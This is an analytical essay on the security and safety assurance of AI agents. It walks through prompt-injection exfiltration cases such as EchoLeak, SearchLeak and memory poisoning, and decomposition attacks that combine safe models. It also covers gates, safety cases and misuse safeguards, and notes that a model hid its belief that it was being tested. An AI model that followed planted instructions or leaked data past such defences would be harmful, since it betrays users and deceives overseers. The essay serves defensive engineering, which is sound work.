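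An agent's memory can pass on an attack in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse an attack that planted instructions in the Memories feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker because later sessions treated the stored text as trustworthy.

### Text that becomes the next component's instruction

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a stranger could steal this information by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer contained an image whose web address included private data, and the browser sent that data outside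 the company when it tried to load the image (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

Several defences stood in the way, and each accepted something it should have stopped.

| Component | What it was trusted to do | What it wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | Instructions that seemed to address the human reader |
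| Copilot's model | Answer from the company's documents | Commands from an outsider's email |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | A link in a notation it did not recognise |
| Browser's list of image hosts | Load images only from approved hosts | An approved Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request |

Aim beat the four defences in stages rather than all at once. Ravia describes getting past the classifier and the link filter first, which produced an attack that needed a click. Loading an image removed the need for the click, and the researchers then searched the list of approved hosts until they found one that would pass the data on. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack on classifiers had worked in the same way. Each defence made more work for the attacker, but because the attack could proceed in stages, that work was added to the total instead of multiplying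 it.

A gate on tool calls would not have helped either, because Copilot made no tool call to send the data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own. It only wrote an answer, and the software that displayed it contacted the network. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless, which is true only if the display software never loads anything automatically.

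Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an older problem in operating systems, in which a program with few privileges uses a more privileged program to reach data that the first cannot read itself. Here the email's sender was not authorized to read the company's files, but the model that read the email was.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it, and no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral suggest several further repairs, including marking text from outside and telling the model not to obey it. This still relies on the model, which is the component that failed. Their proposal to control access according to where text came from is stronger. It would stop an outsider's email from influencing what Copilot does with internal files, as CaMeL does by hiding such text from the model that plans. It would also make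 Copilot less useful, because people often want answers that combine outside emails with internal documents. A less restrictive measure is to block automatic network requests from any answer that outside text could have influenced. The email could still distort the answer, but the private data would stay inside the company unless the user clicked a link.

A similar flaw appeared in the same product a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated the search text in the link as an instruction. A filter made images in Copilot's answers harmless only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Bing's image search, another approved Microsoft service, passed the data to the attacker.

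Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, but its appearance after the first repair suggests that the repair closed particular gaps without changing the design that produced them. Varonis recommends cleaning the text before the browser displays any of it, and removing from the list of approved hosts any service that fetches addresses chosen by its users. With both measures, the data could not have left even if the model had followed every instruction in the link.

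### Permitted steps that add up to harm

In the cases so far, engineers could identify a component that accepted something it should have rejected. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that harm can occur without such a component. They assumed an attacker with access to two models, one that is very capable but refuses harmful requests and one that complies but is too weak to do much damage. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a task to the capable model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one.

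One experiment tested whether AI models could produce working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B then added the hole. Together they succeeded on 43 per cent of 300 tasks. Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama succeeded on at most 3.3 per cent, even when it wrote the program and added the hole in separate steps. The improvement was smaller for Mistral 7B, a weak model that was already fairly good at the task, which succeeded on 24 per cent alone and 50 per cent with Opus.

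These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and GPT-4 judged the results instead of security experts. But success generally rose as either model got stronger. The method also does not depend on any flaw in the capable model, since Opus did nothing its developer would want it to refuse. The tests of Claude Fable 5.1 also succeeded only with a weaker model's help.

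*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point with a very small example. Suppose a forbidden capability $C$ requires both $A$ and $B$:

$$A \wedge B \rightarrow C$$

An agent with only $A$ and an agent with only $B$ can reach $C$ together, but neither can reach it alone, so both pass any test of their individual abilities. The paper concludes that checking each component separately does not formally guarantee that the whole system is safe.

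That conclusion is right about tests of what each component can do alone, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee based on a check that every route to the harm must pass through. If all mail leaves through one gate that blocks unapproved addresses, no combination of agents can mail a file to one. No such check exists for the content claim, because an attacker can combine harmless answers on a computer that the developer never sees.

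A developer could try to detect the pieces of a harmful task with a monitor that connects separate conversations, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) recommends. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out when such a monitor can succeed. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three unrelated people. If the service sees exactly the same requests in both cases, any rule must treat both cases the same way.

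The service may still have indirect evidence, such as the age of an account. If ordinary customers who need such pieces mostly use long-standing accounts, while the attacker uses new ones, the service can be stricter with new accounts and inconvenience few people. This fails if many ordinary customers are also new. It also fails if the attacker can try again after a refusal, because each refusal helps the attacker learn what gets through.

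Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 harmful tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to block at most 1 per cent of those harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within these limits, not even one that was told exactly which piece each request would supply. On types of task the defences had not seen before, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

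These results assume that the service cannot link the attacker's accounts to each other. Sun and colleagues suggest checking identities more reliably, making new accounts costly, or controlling how people use the answers. The content claim may therefore depend partly on the system that registers customers, even though that system contains no AI and most diagrams of an AI stack would leave it out.

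### AGATE and combinations inside one system

An operator can do more to stop an attack when all its steps happen inside one system. *STAC* (2025) tested attacks made up of tool calls that are each harmless on their own. On average, 91 per cent of the 483 attacks succeeded, and prompt-based defences gave only limited protection. To catch such an attack, a check on individual calls would need a record of the earlier ones.

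Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, built a gate that does this. In their example, an agent doing maintenance reads a "deployment check" value from a file and copies it into a public DNS record, as instructed. The value is really the server's secret key, so these two routine steps together publish the key.

AGATE uses ordinary code to check each action that crosses a protected boundary. It first checks whether the operator or a real approval event authorised the action. By default, an approval covers one exact set of arguments and expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A document's claim that the user has approved something does not count as approval. AGATE also checks whether the action carries material from a source that should not reach this destination, by comparing outgoing text with stored fingerprints of short stretches of the text the agent has read. In the example, it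 could recognise the key in the DNS request even though the agent is allowed to use the DNS tool.

This recognition depends on the text staying much the same. In one test, the agent tried to delete emails permanently because a planted note said the user had approved it. AGATE blocked the request, but the agent reworded it, and the second request reached a simulated deletion tool. CaMeL is less vulnerable to rewording because its interpreter follows each value as the program uses it, whereas AGATE has to recognise the value afterwards from what it looks like.

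The matching also interferes with ordinary work. AGATE refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight refusals, five occurred because the agent legitimately reused text it had read, and two because file names happened to match. The eighth correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed because of the refusals.

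It is unclear how much protection AGATE adds. In 12 business tasks with planted attacks, the agent made the kind of call the attacker wanted in all 12 on a platform where AGATE only recorded actions, and in two on a platform where AGATE could block them. One of those two calls was legitimate. The platforms also differed in other ways, and some of the test's instructions reached only the agents on the recording-only platform, so the difference may have little to do with AGATE. Zhang and colleagues say that a controlled comparison still has to be done. They also want the gate to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides up a harmful task, but they call this a research objective that their experiments do not establish.

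AGATE's trusted computing base is fairly large. It includes the code that makes decisions, the operator's declarations, the stored approvals and fingerprints, and the parts of the agent platform that intercept calls and report approvals. If the platform fails to pass AGATE something the agent read, AGATE will not recognise it when the agent sends it out.

### Eleven attacks on agents

Christodorescu and colleagues name the security principles that each of their 11 attacks violated. Their individual descriptions give these totals:

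| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Instructions and data move only where policy permits | 11 |
| Least privilege | A component has no more authority than its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every action passes a check | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the trusted components | 3 |
| Human weak link | Safety does not rest on a person who can be tricked | 1 |

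The paper's summary table differs slightly, and marks a second attack as exploiting a person.

The 11 out of 11 reflects the type of attack collected, because each one begins with a model treating a stranger's text as an instruction, which already violates secure information flow. A collection of sandbox escapes or jailbreaks would have produced different totals. The cases are illustrations, so they can't show which fault is most common in products. One of the researchers writes Embrace The Red, which published at least one of the attacks, so the collection may partly reflect the faults that one person looks for.

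The attacks do show that these faults occur in real products from several companies, and that attackers don't need sophisticated tools to exploit them. Ten of the 11 violated at least one principle besides information flow, so a better boundary further along might have contained the damage after the model was hijacked. For example, the programming agent Devin had a testing tool that could make any part of its machine public, and a hijacked Devin used it to publish all its files. If the tool had been limited to what the tests needed, the same planted instruction would have done much less.

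Ordinary software, like a model, can carry out instructions contained in the text it receives. In an attack on the chatbot DeepSeek, the model's output contained a script, and the victim's browser ran it. In another attack, a command-line tool printed a model's output without removing the hidden codes that control a terminal, and the terminal executed them. Engineers have known for decades how to clean text before passing it to browsers and terminals, but they had apparently not thought that a model's output needed cleaning.

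### Testing a boundary with a hostile component

Many of these faults would have been easier to find if the designers had assumed that the model was already working for an attacker. Brauchler (2024) calls this approach Models-As-Threat-Actors in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler described it as replacing every model in the design with an attacker and working out what that attacker could do. A milder version replaces only the models that receive untrusted data.

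The next step is to list everything that crosses from the hostile side and find out who reads it. Brauchler suggests a table that pairs each source of a model's input with each consumer of its output. Cohen and colleagues ask similar questions about programming agents, including what the agent can write, which programs trust it, and which of them run code outside the agent's limits. For the invoice assistant, part of the list might look like this:

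| What the hostile model produces | Who reads it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to the user | The app that displays it | Does the app load images by itself? |
| A file in the script's folder | The user's spreadsheet program | Can the file run code when it opens? |
| A new contact | The permission gate | Does adding a contact approve its address? |
| A note for later | The model in the next session | Does the note count as the user's instruction? |
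| A summary for another agent | That agent's planner | Does it arrive as data or as a request? |

An engineer can then run the test without a model by writing the worst possible output by hand and sending it across each boundary. This takes less work than trying to trick the model, and the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists tricks. The result usually still holds for a new model if it has no new tools, but a sandbox needs a new test for each more skilful model.

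Completing the list is difficult. Cursor's designers presumably knew about the Python extension, but not that it let the agent escape the sandbox through the project folder. An operator can look for unexpected programs by recording which ones open the agent's files during a few days of ordinary work. This will miss programs that run rarely, and any software update can add a new one, so limiting what the agent can write is safer. If it can leave only plain text and numbers in its folder, an unknown program that reads them is much less likely to run something harmful.

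The operator should repeat the test, assuming each time that a different component is hostile, especially the services that the sandbox is allowed to contact. If OpenAI had assumed that its package server was hostile, a review of the design would have shown that it failed the test, because the server could reach both the agents and the internet.

The quality claim fails this test immediately, because every boundary will let a wrong total through.

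## Combining component guarantees and measuring who carries the load

Engineers who have tested every boundary still have only separate results, such as a proof about the address check, a record of failed escapes from the sandbox, and some hours of attacks on a classifier. None of these covers the assistant as a whole. A safety case combines them as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957.

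A common format separates claims, arguments and evidence. For the data claim, the argument might be that private files can leave only through the assistant's tools, that every tool passes through the permission gate, and that the gate refuses unapproved addresses. The evidence would be a list of the tools, a proof of the gate's code and a review of its settings. The argument needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. If the app that displays replies can load images from the web, files can also leave that way, and even a flawless proof of the gate no longer supports the claim.

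### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component delivers a property if its inputs or environment satisfy an assumption. The gate guarantees that no mail goes to an unapproved address, assuming that the assistant can't edit the address book and that no other program can use the mail password. Other components must guarantee those assumptions. The runtime can stop the assistant from editing the address book, and the sandbox can keep the password away from its scripts. Engineers can repeat this for each contract until every assumption is either guaranteed by a component or stated as a fact about the outside world.

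A contract promises nothing once its assumption fails, as OpenAI found when its package server did more than deliver packages.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to agents built on language models, with each layer's guarantee serving as the next layer's assumption. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the request and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. The operational layer uses sensors to check that the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves, and stops it if someone steps into the corridor.

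Let $U$, $O$ and $F$ stand for the user, operational and functional layers delivering their guarantees. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U) \times P(O \mid U) \times P(F \mid U, O)$$

This is exact and doesn't require the layers to fail independently, because each factor counts only the runs in which the earlier layers worked. Someone who knows only how often each layer works overall can still use a lower bound:

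$$P(\text{safe}) \ge P(U) + P(O) + P(F) - 2$$

Suppose each of three layers fails in 1 per cent of runs. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so 3 per cent of runs go wrong and 97 per cent are safe. Assuming the layers fail independently would raise the safe share only to 97.03 per cent.

Overlapping failures make the system safer here. If all three layers failed in exactly the same runs, 99 per cent of runs would be safe. For a model and its monitor, overlap makes harm more likely, because harm occurs only when both fail. Before combining any numbers, an engineer therefore has to establish whether one failure is enough to cause harm or several components must fail together.

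When the failure of any one layer makes the whole system fail, a strong layer can't make up for a weak one. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with three layers whose success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent guarantee 77 per cent overall. If the operational layer drops from 90 to 75 per cent, the guarantee falls to 62 per cent. Raising both of the other layers to 99 per cent would lift it only to 73 per cent.

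They also give a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. It is really an upper bound, because it counts a run in which all three layers fail as safe. In their own example it slightly overstates safety, giving 83.0 per cent where the exact calculation from the same failure rates gives 82.6 per cent. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 81 per cent.

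Getting trustworthy inputs for these formulas is harder than using them. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so ordinary statistics for independent trials don't apply. Each new version of the model also requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a target for certification, not yet a way to certify a product. They would also like contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as an assumption becomes less true. That requires measuring how far behaviour has strayed. Such measures exist for speed and time but not for the meaning of a text. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still listed the step from component evidence to system claims as an open challenge.

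### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified layers. They start from three requirements. The plan must be checked before the robot acts, since physical actions are often irreversible. The surroundings can be checked only after the sensors have observed them, and a movement can be checked only once it is happening. They conclude that a design with fewer layers either violates a requirement or contains the missing boundary in a hidden form.

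The requirements come close to assuming the conclusion, since they already place three checks at three different times. Allowing hidden boundaries also makes the conclusion hard to refute, because any two-layer design that worked would count as a three-layer design with a hidden boundary.

The argument also depends on the robot. When the invoice assistant is ready to send a message, the gate has access to the recipient, the source of the address and what the user has approved. A single check then can support the data claim, provided that none of the assistant's earlier actions could have sent data out. An even cruder measure, permanently blocking network access, works for the containment claim. The block doesn't interfere with a script that only adds up invoices, because the script needs no network, although Bensalem and colleagues dismiss worst-case restrictions as too conservative for practical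 use.

A check can't certify what it can't yet observe, such as an email that the assistant opens three steps later. The number of checks a claim needs therefore depends on when the relevant information arrives. An agent that reads something new at every step may need a check at every step.

### Exposure over many actions

If each task is guaranteed a 97 per cent chance of going right, the guaranteed chance that 100 independent tasks all go right is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 per cent. Similarly, if each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 independent actions is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63 per cent. At ten tool calls per task, 10,000 actions make up 1,000 tasks, which an office of 50 people could reach in a month. Keeping the risk over those 10,000 actions below 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in a million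 per action.

If failures come in clusters, the chance of having at least one is lower, but the expected number is still one. The operator would have more months with no failures and some months with many.

If 1 in 10,000 is instead the chance that a proven gate has any flaw, as with the reactor's simple channel, the risk doesn't grow with the number of messages. A safety case that lists "1 in 10,000" without saying what it counts could therefore mean a 63 per cent risk or a 0.01 per cent risk over the same period.

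Even with a perfect gate, the risk of something bypassing it can grow over time, because people keep changing the system. If each month's new tools and settings had a 1 per cent chance of opening a route past the gate, the chance of at least one such route opening within three years would be about 30 per cent.

### Safety load as a number

Reliability engineers have a measure that fits safety load closely. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) credits it to Birnbaum (1969). The Birnbaum importance of a component is the rise in the system's risk when that component goes from working to failed and everything else stays the same:

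$$I = P(\text{harm if the component has failed}) - P(\text{harm if it works})$$

*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) explains that an engineer can measure how much a component affects a system's risk by calculating that risk twice, changing only the component's value.

Suppose three barriers stand between a planted instruction and a leaked file, and the file leaks only if all three fail. The model follows the instruction with probability 0.05, a classifier misses it with probability 0.1, and the gate lets the message out with probability 0.001. These numbers are illustrative. If the barriers fail independently, the risk is $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.001$, or 5 in a million. Now suppose an attacker finds a wording that always defeats the model and the classifier. Only the gate can then stop the leak, so the risk rises 200-fold to 1 in 1,000.

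| Barrier | Chance of failure in ordinary use | Importance in ordinary use | Importance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Classifier | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Model | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The gate is the most reliable barrier and also the most important, even in ordinary use, because the other two fail often enough that it is sometimes the last one left. Under attack its importance is 1, meaning the file leaks exactly when the gate fails. Reducing the classifier's miss rate on ordinary attempts from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the ordinary risk tenfold but would not change the risk from this attacker.

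Deciding where to spend money takes more than a component's importance. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* suggests combining importance with the component's own risk. In ordinary use, multiplying each barrier's importance by its chance of failure gives the same result for all three, 5 in a million. Halving any barrier's failure rate would halve the total risk, so the cheapest of these improvements is the best. Other importance measures can even reverse the ranking, as *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) shows for a system that works as long as two of its three components do. A safety case that gives an importance figure should therefore name the measure.

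The ordinary figures assume that the model and the classifier fail independently. If their failures overlapped as much as their failure rates allow, both would fail on 5 per cent of cases instead of 0.5 per cent, and the ordinary risk would be ten times higher. An operator can measure the classifier's importance better by switching it off and rerunning the same cases, as Anthropic did with its attackers' prompts, than by looking only at cases where it happened to fail. Those cases are probably hard for the model too, so they would exaggerate the classifier's importance.

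### Guarantees that do not survive combination

A system can lack a property that every one of its components has. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reports that Daryl McCullough showed this in the 1980s for several standard definitions of secrecy. One of them, deducibility security, requires that an outsider's observations never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two programs each send and receive secret messages, and each publicly announces whether its total number of messages sent and received is odd or even. Each sends a random number of messages, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about what it received. If each program sends its messages only to the other, every message between them appears in both counts. If one then announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that at least one secret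 message came from outside the pair.

The leak depends on messages going in both directions. If one program sent its messages elsewhere, their random number would hide the answer again. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related secrecy property, survives combination when there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. AI agents have a lot of feedback, since the result of each tool call goes back to the model. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, offered another remedy, a stricter property called restrictiveness, which the combined system has whenever every component has it.

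Whether separate proofs about the gate and the sandbox are enough depends on how the operator words the data claim. They can establish that "no private file goes to an unapproved address." A single run either obeys or breaks that rule, and if a component obeys it in every environment, connecting it to others can't make it break the rule. The proofs may not establish that "nobody can learn anything about the private files," because testing that claim means comparing all the runs that would look the same to an observer.

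Contracts can also help with data flow. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020) has each component declare which flows it assumes, guarantees and forbids, and derives the restrictions on the combined system. In one example, a secret key goes through two intermediate steps that are each permitted and reaches a place the interface forbids. Connections between agents create similar paths. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a client that connects to one server, which passes requests on to another. Text planted at the second server can reach the client, which has no way to verify the chain.

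### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (as quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). The trade magazine Control reports her view that accidents increasingly happen even though nothing failed, because of problems in the design and in how the components interact. DNV's *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* also states that nobody can determine a system's safety from the reliability of its components.

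We can accept all of this and still argue for partial assurance. We would make a claim about the whole assistant, rather than call the gate safe, and show that certain properties of the components are enough to support that claim, given how they are connected. Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a problem of control, and a gate that all mail must pass through controls how the other components interact.

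The objection is stronger against the assumptions. Someone has to think of every route by which a file could leave, and the designers of Microsoft 365 Copilot apparently did not think of an image that their own approved service would fetch. The blank displays on Flight 903 also fit Leveson's description, since the monitor did what its designers specified. The example of the forgotten second mailbox suggests that the objection may be decisive against the quality claim.

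### Published methods for AI safety cases

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, so the case doesn't depend on whether the safeguards work. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model may be capable and relies on the measures around it. Once a developer treats its model as able to help someone make a known weapon, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1, it can make only a control case for the content claim.

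The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, from the University of York, covers much more. Its top level is an ethical argument about whether the benefits and risks are shared fairly. This is supported by arguments about each system, which identify hazards and the controls on them, and those are supported by arguments about the models. Habli and colleagues explicitly allow for partial assurance. In their drone example, a monitor limits sudden changes of direction requested by an AI component, which may reduce the assurance that the component itself needs.

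Another of their examples shows how a hazard in the wider system becomes a requirement on the model. A model for treating sepsis recommended large jumps between consecutive doses of a drug in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made such jumps in 3 per cent. Changes to the model's inputs and training reduced its rate to 8 per cent. A hospital could also have ordinary code hold every large jump for a doctor to review, so the claim would no longer depend on the model's training. But the code could not decide whether a particular jump was right, since clinicians sometimes have good reason to make one.

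The BIG argument organises evidence but has no rule for combining probabilities. Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, tries to automate the combination. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record tied to an exact version of a model or dataset. Software combines the records and blocks any release that violates the developer's policy. This should make it hard to release a new model on old evidence, but the rules for combining scores need care. Zhao suggests that a "conservative" score for two models that vote together is the lower of their scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the vote is right only when both models are, the guaranteed figure is $0.8 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.4$.

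*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable templates and explains why older safety cases fit AI badly. Engineers can certify an aircraft or reactor design and then keep it fixed, but the operator of an AI product often rents the model from another company, which may update it without notice. Many AI safety cases also have no correct answer to test against, so the argument is only that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

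None of these methods has a long record with AI, and the evidence for them is thin even in older industries. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

### A worked case for misuse safeguards

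*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of an argument for something like the content claim. In it, a hypothetical developer claims that an assistant with safeguards does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold. The argument concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend and uses evidence about time.

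A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. Banning members' accounts would disrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The total time reflects the combined effect of the classifiers, the model's refusals and the bans, so the developer doesn't have to assume that they fail independently.

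A simple model turns this time into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day. Without safeguards that takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 80 days. In symbols, with $r$ requests at a rate of $Q$ per day and $E(r)$ days of evasion,

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

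where $p(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ days. Experts estimate how many people attempt this each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. The developer multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. If few novices persist for 80 days, the safeguards prevent most of the harm that an unguarded assistant would add.

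The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because weapons projects take time. The same reasoning would fail for a harm that someone could cause in a day.

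The argument's structure is more convincing than the numbers would be. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Several supporting claims rest on expert judgement alone, including that the test requests represent what real attackers would ask. Time is also a less stable measure than it was in 2025, because attackers can now, with little effort of their own, have an AI system search for jailbreaks.

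Another premise that needs review is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. This was based partly on the fact that models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. Since then, Anthropic has found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not write this down. That doesn't prove that any model has faked its results, but a developer would now need new evidence to rely on this premise.

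### What would reopen the argument for the assistant

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety case state which changes or observations require the developer to restrict the system or validate it again. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter and does not let evidence from one deployment count towards another. That rule is a sensible default for tests of a model. But a proof of the gate's code doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid when a supplier replaces the model. This is one of the main practical benefits of a partition for an operator who can't control model updates.

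The table applies this to the invoice assistant. It assumes that users may approve new addresses and that scripts run in a microVM.

| Claim | What carries it | Evidence needed | What should reopen the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Permission gate | Proof or full review of its code, and a list of every route by which data can leave | A new tool, or any other new route out |
| Data | Address book and labels on strangers' data | Review of who can change them | The assistant gains a way to edit either |
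| Data | App that displays replies | Test that it loads nothing automatically | An update to the app |
| Data | User who approves new addresses | Measured rate of catching false ones | A wrong approval, or a large rise in requests |
| Containment | MicroVM software, host kernel and hardware | Review of the exposed code, and escape attempts by the strongest available model | A stronger model, or a newly discovered flaw |
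| Containment | Network settings and every service within reach | Connection test before each session | A new permitted host, or an alarm nobody can explain |
| Containment | Program that copies files in and out | Tests with hostile files | A new file type, or a new program that opens the files |
| Content | Safety classifiers and the model's refusals | Attacks by skilled people and current automated tools, at the thresholds in use | A new jailbreak, model version or threshold, or a cheaper way to attack |
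| Content | Code that withholds text until the classifiers have scored it | Proof or full review | Any change to that code |
| Content | Account checks and security of the model's weights | Attempts to open many accounts, and a security audit | Signs that one person uses many accounts, or a theft of the weights |
| Quality | The model | Error rates on real tasks of each kind, as judged by people | A new model version or kind of task |
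| Quality | Monitor and independent checks, such as bank records | Miss rates on the model's own mistakes | A serious error that every check missed |
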